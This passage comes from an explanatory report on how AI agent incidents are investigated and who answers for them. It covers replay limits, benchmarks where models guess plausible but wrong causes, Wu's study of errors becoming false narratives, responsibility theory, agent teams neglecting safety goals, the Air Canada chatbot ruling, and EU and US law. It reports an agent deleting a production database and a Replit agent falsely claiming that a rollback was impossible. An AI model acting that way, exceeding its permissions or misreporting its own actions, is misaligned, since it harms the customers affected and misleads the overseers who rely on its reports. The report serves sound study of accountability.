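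This is an argument rather than an experiment, but one company's experience partly supports it. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draft postmortems from incident records and Slack messages. The models were good at recalling exact events, but people were better at explaining the surrounding systems and how to prevent a repeat. The models sometimes relied on outdated messages, such as an early statement that an incident affected all regions, when a later one limited the data loss to customers in a single region. However, Datadog had given the models no information about its infrastructure, so they had little chance of working out causes.

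Reports by people can be poor too. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) compared developers' reports of 100 software crashes with versions that a model had expanded. The model's versions always named the method (a small unit of code) that had caused the crash, while the developers' reports named it in 42% of cases. But when the model was used in the simpler of two ways, its reports stopped at the immediate cause in 54% of cases. A model may therefore improve a report's account of where something failed more than its account of why.

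### When a replay doesn't reproduce the fault

An engineer who doubts a draft might rerun the agent to see whether the same thing happens, but a few reruns may not reproduce a real mistake. If the agent in the invented run misreads the database 30% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that five reruns will all avoid the mistake (0.7⁵).

Turning randomness off may not solve this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that a model's output on a company's servers can still vary, because tiny rounding differences depend on how many requests the server processes together. The researchers did get exact replays from a model on their own machine when they fixed its random numbers and ran one request at a time.

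The agent's environment can also vary. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeated the recorded steps of 94 software-repair runs and got matching results in 70. The other 24 printed values that change with each execution, such as random tokens. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a valid replay needs a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. An ordinary transcript may lack several of these.

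A report that an incident was "reproduced" should also specify what matched. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between matches in printed output, in database changes, and in hidden state that a later program might need. Many replays that failed its strict text comparison still passed its checks of the final database. A replay may therefore have reproduced the damage even if its wording differed, and matching wording doesn't rule out differences that nobody checked.

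### A high score for the wrong cause

Models can produce plausible causes even when they have little evidence. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 published incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the repair and had GPT-4.1 summarize the rest. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and six open models to name each incident's cause from its title and summary.

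The researchers first used automatic metrics to compare each answer with the cause the engineers had published. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, GPT-4.1's top answers averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100, depending on the source of the reports. The weakest model scored about 77 to 79. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, no model's top answers averaged more than 3.1 out of 100. Neither metric measures how often the models found the right cause.

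Tran and colleagues checked by hand three models' answers for 125 incidents, 25 from each of five sources. Of the 375 answers, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those were precise.

| Verdict on the predicted cause | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but missing details | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Correct, with some false facts | 0 | 2 | 0 |
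| Wrong, with false facts | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 20 | 31 | 22 |
| No cause given, for lack of evidence | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong for another or unknown reason | 28 | 37 | 38 |

Tran and colleagues describe false facts and faulty reasoning as the dominant errors. Together these account for more than half of the failures, but the largest single category is "other". The models declined to name a cause in only 16 cases, although the researchers think many errors came from summaries with too little evidence.

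A wrong answer can score well. In July 2022, for example, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer shared words such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct one, which raised its score.

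Tran and colleagues explain that published causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. A usually appears in the summary, so a model can repeat it, guess B and still get a high score. A report on the invented run could do the same by stating that the company lost its records "due to a failure in the cleanup process". This would sound like an explanation without identifying the misread database, the approval or the token.

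Le and colleagues found at Datadog that drafts that closely resembled human postmortems were not always accurate or complete. They also could not be sure that the human version was more accurate. An operator that chooses a reporting model by how closely its drafts resemble old reports may therefore be selecting for style.

The 26.4% figure is less useful for predicting how well a model would do after a real accident. The models had no logs, the study gives no results for engineers working from the same summaries, and better models are now available. The published causes may also be incomplete, because companies choose what to disclose.

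### Reasoning failures when the evidence is available

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave models more information, including alerts and a map of how each application's parts depended on one another. The study used 300 faults from two test applications. Six open models made 48,000 attempts in total to diagnose the faults, either in a single pass or by using tools to explore the map. Each attempt had to produce three hypotheses, each naming a faulty component and a type of fault.

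Even the best model was usually wrong. Its three hypotheses included the right combination in 36% of cases for the simpler application and 9% for the more complex one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%, so the models were clearly using the evidence.

The researchers then had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the attempts, and it found an average of about five kinds per attempt. Some models cited alerts that did not exist or got the order of events wrong. Others blamed the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it, much like the answers that repeated A and missed B.

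The clearest warning signs of a wrong answer were settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and difficult faults may have caused both the poor reasoning and the wrong answers. Still, a reviewer can look for these signs without knowing the true cause of the fault.

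Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld alerts about calls between services, because the models had focused on those calls and neglected other connections. Chen and colleagues, however, found that fuller records of agent runs made attribution more accurate. An operator should therefore keep the complete record but may get a better draft by giving the model only part of it.

Both cloud studies involve faults that spread through many connected programs, which a model has to infer from summaries or alerts. An agent's transcript is often a single ordered text that includes the commands themselves, so finding the cause may be easier, but an agent can also do damage without setting off an alert. The studies' accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to agent runs. Models investigating agent runs probably also settle early on a plausible cause. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search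 Problem* (2026) cites research that found this tendency in models reading long agent logs.

### Errors that turned into stories

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in an agent system in daily use. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs that sends digests and other messages through chat apps. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problems. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

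In four incidents, the system turned an error into false but plausible text. One began with a single malformed character:

1. The character, in text collected from the web, broke a request to a model.
2. The request came back with an error message containing the words "Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message into the output that another program was collecting as data.
4. A model received the data with an instruction to find connections, and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which had not happened.
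5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

In another incident, the software stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting. A model that writes incident reports could make a similar mistake if its input mixes log entries with error messages from the software that collected them.

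Wu considers this class of failure specific to systems that use language models, but one of the four cases fits poorly. In a weekly review job, the call to the model failed, so a simple script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that a model had written it. Ordinary software can also disguise an error, though a model can do so in much more convincing prose.

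### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's review protocol requires a full account of the causes before anyone tries to fix the failure. The reviewer traces events from the first fault to what the user saw, reconstructs the timeline and explains why the failure happened then and not earlier. The reviewer also identifies three layers: the trigger, which is the event that started the failure; the amplifier, which is the design flaw that let it spread; and the concealer, which is whatever hid it until a person noticed.

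The malformed character triggered the invented crisis, and the logging function amplified it. Wu argues that repairing only the trigger is superficial, because another bad character will always appear. The most important repair was a small change that kept diagnostic messages out of the data. According to Wu, every failure that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only the trigger.

In the case of the deleted database, the protocol would identify the misreading as the trigger and the token as the amplifier, because the token allowed the misreading to cause the loss of live records. The reviewing model's approval fits the role of concealer less well, since it hid the mistake until the script ran but the deletion itself was not silent. The protocol improves on a search for one decisive step because the report has to consider the token, provided that the reviewer looks beyond the transcript.

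People found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study by reading the assistant's output. Wu also tested the system's checks against 15 of the incidents. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while those added afterwards would have stopped 13 from recurring. Lessons from old postmortems can therefore be good at preventing repeats and still miss new kinds of failure.

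The longest failure, a broken backup, lasted 60 days partly because the diagnostic tools had no permission to inspect the disk. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An incident report needs to distinguish a check that found no problem from one that lacked access.

The study is partly one model's account of what other models did. The assistant ran mainly on Qwen3 models, while Anthropic's Claude helped Wu build the system, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper. Wu discloses this and has published all 22 postmortems for others to check. Wu writes that an AI collaborator tends to jump from a symptom to a plausible repair, which is one reason the protocol is so strict. In one case, five repairs in a row failed to fix a problem that only required copying a file.

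The study covers one system with one human operator, and no one outside the study classified the incidents. It includes only failures that somebody eventually found, and the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive user. The study is good evidence that errors can turn into convincing stories, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### What makes a report checkable

None of these studies compared incident reports with and without the safeguards below. Related experiments support some of them, while others are based on reasoning or on what companies already do.

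An incident report should name the model that acted and the model that wrote the report, give their versions, and note any change of model during the run. The names should come from the software's records, since models often misidentify their own work. No one has tested whether these labels help readers assign blame correctly.

Every claim in an incident report should link to a log entry. In *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis, Ma, Yang and Chen explain that the most informative entries are often rare or buried among routine messages, so readers need help to find them. Links matter even when the conclusion is right. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which an agent named the correct component and cause without collecting the required evidence. Datadog's drafts cited Slack messages for important statements, but Le and colleagues don't report whether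 this reduced errors. Someone still has to check the links, because the same record can support several explanations, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns.

The report should also mark inferences as inferences. For the invented run, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The acting agent ran the script that deleted the production database | Step 6: command and result | Recorded |
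| The reviewing model approved the script | Step 5: its reply | Recorded |
| The acting agent took the database for a test system | Step 2: what it wrote before acting | Inference |
| The database's name caused the mistake | None yet; needs replays with another name | Guess |
| The token allowed the deletion of any database | Access settings, outside the transcript | Recorded |

Wu's system is the closest thing to a test of such labels. It required models to mark claims as having strong or weak evidence and added other safeguards against made-up claims. In one job, the kinds of unsupported wording that Wu had targeted fell by 53% to 92%, while labelled claims rose from none to about nine a day. But several changes happened at once, the job did not involve writing incident reports, and the count measured how claims were worded, not whether they were true.

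An incident report should cover permissions and human decisions separately, since the transcript may contain neither. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools among the possible causes of an incident and recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. This proposal has not been tested, but the PocketOS case shows why it makes sense, because the agent's confession left out the token. Wu would also include how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it.

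Keeping the raw log has the best experimental support. Arslan's auditor did far better with the original documents when no agent had suggested the true origin. A replay also can't reliably recreate a lost log. The case for keeping the model's first draft rests only on reasoning. The draft lets a later reader see what people changed. If it mentioned the token's broad permissions and the final version doesn't, somebody should be able to explain the deletion.

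A named person should sign an incident report written by a model. Google has senior engineers review drafts and ask, among other things, whether the root cause analysis goes deep enough. It considers an unreviewed postmortem no better than none. Datadog's current product gives each postmortem an owner, by default the user who generated it. That person may have had no part in the investigation or have a personal interest in its result.

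No study cited here tested whether a signature makes a report more accurate, and a busy manager can sign a fluent draft without opening its links. A signature should therefore mean that the signer has checked the evidence. This is separate from any legal duty to report. In the invented run, the engineer who issued the token should give evidence, but someone else should sign the report.

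## Who must answer for the run and for the report

A manager who signs an incident report takes on the job of defending it, but may have had no part in the accident. The model that drafted the report may have had no part in the accident either. Someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another, so separating several meanings of "responsible" helps to work out what each party owes.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

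Causal responsibility is the simplest of the four senses. A party has it if something it did, or failed to do, helped bring about the outcome. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood, but it can't be responsible in the other three senses, which involve judging somebody.

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). As Levy explains the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to people when it expresses who they are and what they value. They are accountable for it when others can fairly sanction them for it. A miser who never buys a friend a drink shows a flaw of character, but nobody has a right to fine him.

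Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of responsibility also needs answerability, which another influential account had merged with attributability. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability evaluates character, answerability evaluates judgement, and accountability evaluates regard for others. In the invented run, the engineer issued a token that could delete any database. People might ask whether this was typical of the engineer's carelessness, what reasons the engineer had, or whether it showed too little concern for the customers whose records were at risk.

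Shoemaker's answerability is narrower than the everyday kind, because it covers justifying an action but not putting it right.

The table applies the four meanings to the deletion in the invented run. "Developer" means the company that trained the acting agent's model.

| Kind of responsibility | Acting agent | Narrating model | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes, it ran the script | No | Yes, it set the task and the permissions | Perhaps, if training made the misreading likely |
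| Attributability | Disputed | No | Yes, for its choice of permissions | Yes, for its decision to release the model |
| Answerability | Doubtful | Only for the report, if at all | Yes | Yes, for the model's design and testing |
| Accountability | No | No | Yes | Depends on contracts and law |

Attributability is disputed because a model can have stable tendencies. If the agent mistakes the production database for a test system in 30 of 100 replays, an engineer can fairly call the model careless about this. But Watson's idea requires more than a tendency, and a misreading does not express a view about whether customers' records matter. An agent that wrote "the customers can manage without their records" before deleting them would be a stronger case for attributability, if one accepts that a model's written reasoning can express values.

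According to *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on the same distinctions in law, people who hold someone answerable must consider that person's capacities both when they acted and when they answer. A model in a new session may only be able to interpret the log, but it can still point to the evidence for each sentence of its report.

The entries for accountability are the least doubtful. Engineers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, which may prevent another accident. Someone who thinks models have interests might even call withdrawal a punishment, but the company's customers would get nothing from it.

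### What "I take responsibility" can transfer

When the head of a company takes responsibility for an employee's mistake, they promise to explain it and repair the damage. This doesn't mean they caused the mistake. People can rely on the promise because the head could lose money, their job or their reputation by breaking it, and has authority over the repair.

When a model explaining another model's actions writes "I take responsibility", the sentence does not change what caused the deletion or give the customers anyone new to claim from. It also does not release anyone who was already responsible, just as a debtor can't escape a debt by persuading a penniless stranger to claim it. The model could speak for the company if the company had authorised it, but the obligation would then be the company's.

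Laboratories want their models to admit mistakes. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment.

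When a model takes over another's run, the request to take ownership can conflict with the request to be honest about what it did and did not do. If the successor takes ownership of everything in the assistant's turns, it will claim mistakes it did not make. To be honest about its own part, it has to identify its predecessor's turns, which models often can't do.

By the constitution's standard, the PocketOS confession, which came from a Claude model, was both too harsh and incomplete.

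Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, models should limit the side effects of their actions and communicate them. This is closer to a duty to report damage than to a norm about accepting blame. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they are not evidence that the models behave this way.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

If models can't be accountable, we could hold the people behind them responsible instead, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this would sometimes be unjust.

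The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through instructions that specify what the machine will do. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because its signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

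Matthias then adds five premises about machines that learn:

1. As programming moves from hand-written instructions to neural networks and programs that evolve, programmers lose the ability to know and check what their machines will do.
2. The machines' behaviour depends more and more on their surroundings and less on a fixed initial program.
3. To adapt to new situations, the machines have to learn while they work, so they also have to make mistakes while they work.
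4. People often cannot supervise the machines, because the machines have more information, act too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without them.

Matthias concludes that machines will increasingly act in ways that nobody controls enough to be justly held responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory.

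The first two premises describe language-model agents well, but the third fits less well. An agent's weights usually stay the same during a run, so a developer or operator can test the model many times before relying on it. Matthias anticipates an appeal to statistics and replies that a 97% success rate does not rule out error, so it does not settle who is responsible. But an operator who knows that an agent gets 3% of deletions wrong has important information for deciding whether to let it delete things unsupervised.

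The PocketOS case supports the fourth premise up to a point. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in. But Railway later introduced a 48-hour delay, which gives people time to reverse a deletion without watching the agent, so they can control the consequences without controlling each action. As for the fifth premise, a company may well need agents, but it rarely needs agents that can reach a token with power over every database.

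The best-known reply to Matthias is that people who deploy an unpredictable system accept its unpredictability. They may not foresee a particular mistake, but they know that mistakes will happen, and they decide how much damage a mistake can do. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for what a lift did on a given day.

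This reply works best against people who knew the risk and had a choice. An engineer who knowingly gives an agent full permissions has accepted more risk than Crane, whose access token had permissions that its setup screen did not make obvious. The drivers whose bookings disappeared from PocketOS had not accepted any risk. There may also be accidents in which everyone took sensible precautions and the model still happened to generate an unlikely output that led to disaster. In those cases, Matthias seems right that nobody deserves blame.

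Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, the law can make a company compensate the people affected, on the grounds that it profits from the activity and can insure against the losses. Matthias, however, mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that the manufacturer or operator can be neither morally responsible nor liable.

### Many hands and the nearest person

In most agent accidents, several people had some control. The same difficulty arises in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to determine who is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wanted to judge officials one by one, by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected always blaming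 the person at the top, and also blaming only the organisation, which lets every individual off.

In the invented run, this would mean questioning the engineer about the token, and also questioning whoever relied on a single reviewing model and whoever went without a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible. A report with a single "I" makes this harder still, because it makes several people's decisions look like one author's.

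In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the public discussion afterward focused more on the pilots' errors than on how years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

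In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been watching a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety practices. The person closest to an accident can therefore be at fault and still take more of the blame than they should.

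The person nearest to an AI agent's actions is often the user who typed the request or approved a command. Someone who has to approve dozens of commands an hour formally has control but may have little chance to check any of them. The same could happen to the person who signs an incident report if the company gives them a fluent draft and no access to the logs.

A confession can also turn the acting agent into a crumple zone, which takes the blame for other people's decisions. This helps everyone who had a say in the agent's permissions avoid responsibility, though it isn't unfair to the agent in the way it would be to a pilot.

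### Naming one agent in a team

Agents in a team can also each fail to take responsibility for a problem. People are less likely to act on a problem when they are in a group than when they are alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the researchers could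 see which one the agents gave up.

Single agents wrote some of the programs, and teams wrote the rest, with a manager dividing the work among eight coders who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

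Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did discover this. It is sensible for one coder to stick to an assigned module, but if every coder does so, nobody checks the whole program.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. It worked better when the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, which was effective with three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

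The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged across the models. The third column shows the improvement that remained after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair | Share explained |
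|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly by getting the program tested and repaired. The document hardly affected testing or repair, and the researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own modules. The analysis is statistical, so it can't rule out that the runs with more testing were better in other ways too. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant.

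The evidence from the other tasks is more mixed. When the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, discovery and repair consistently explained part of the gap. In a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

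"Everyone is responsible" failed in these teams much as Thompson thought it would in government. But making an agent the safety lead gives it a job without making it accountable if patients come to harm. The appointment does make an investigation easier, because the lead's transcript should show whether anyone tested the finished program. The result also suggests that when several agents contribute to an incident report, one should have the job of checking the whole report and the power to correct it, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this.

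### Air Canada's chatbot

The law has mostly treated a company's AI system as part of the company. A clear example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong. A page linked from the same answer gave the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused a refund.

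Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers also found that Moffatt, the customer, did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

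The case concerned a false statement, so its reasoning applies more directly to a model that reports what another did than to an agent that deletes a database. Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. A customer could argue the same about a false incident report. If Lemkin had believed the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible and had paid someone to rebuild the data, he could have tried to claim that expense. But courts elsewhere don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and a business customer's contract may limit what the customer can recover.

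Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that this evidence would probably not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator that fails to keep the transcript of a disputed run might face the same inference.

### European rules on logs, incidents and defects

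The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work. The Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities, and the provider generally has 15 days to report it. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

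These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, an agent that tidies a company's databases will often fall outside the high-risk categories. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. But a serious incident is one that causes harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so deleting a folder usually would not count.

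Compensation comes under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer in Matthias's lift example therefore couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own program. It might still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

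The directive would do little for PocketOS. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it covers lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. A family that lost its photographs to a defective agent might have a claim, but a company that lost its bookings would have to rely on its contracts and national law.

The rules on evidence could matter more for model-written accounts. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form. A company with a million lines of logs might well use a model to write that version, in which case the claimant should insist on getting the logs too.

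The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left. Recent incidents with agents have revived the debate, including the question of who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on sale.

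### American reporting law and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold is high enough that a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Because the duty falls on developers, a company like PocketOS that only uses a model does not have to report.

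The July 2026 text of a federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would go further by listing loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury. Trahan has since revised the bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that she has also proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

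The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, contains the most ambitious liability proposal. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Because the rule covers unintended actions, a developer could hardly defend itself by saying it had not foreseen what the model would do. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

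How much this would change depends on who counts as a third party. PocketOS was the agent's user, so it might not qualify, while the car rental firms that lost their bookings would have a better case. Developers could reasonably be made to pay, because they can test a model before release and spread the cost of accidents over millions of users. But they don't choose the permissions in each customer's systems, and if they paid for every accident, operators would have less reason to restrict their tokens or keep backups. A good rule would probably divide the cost between the two.

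*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's incident reporting and civil penalties. Penalties can deter a company from hiding an accident, but they do not normally compensate the people it harmed.

### When a model drafts the required report

None of the laws in force has a special rule for an incident report drafted by a model, and the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention one. The company is responsible for reporting, whoever or whatever writes the text. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for some statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that submitted a model's draft without checking it against the logs would have trouble showing that it acted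 reasonably.

The AI Act's transparency rules come closest to addressing the subject. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This requirement could cover a public postmortem of a major outage, but not a confidential report to a regulator. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. A company can therefore publish a model's postmortem without telling readers that a model wrote it, if a manager reviews and signs it.
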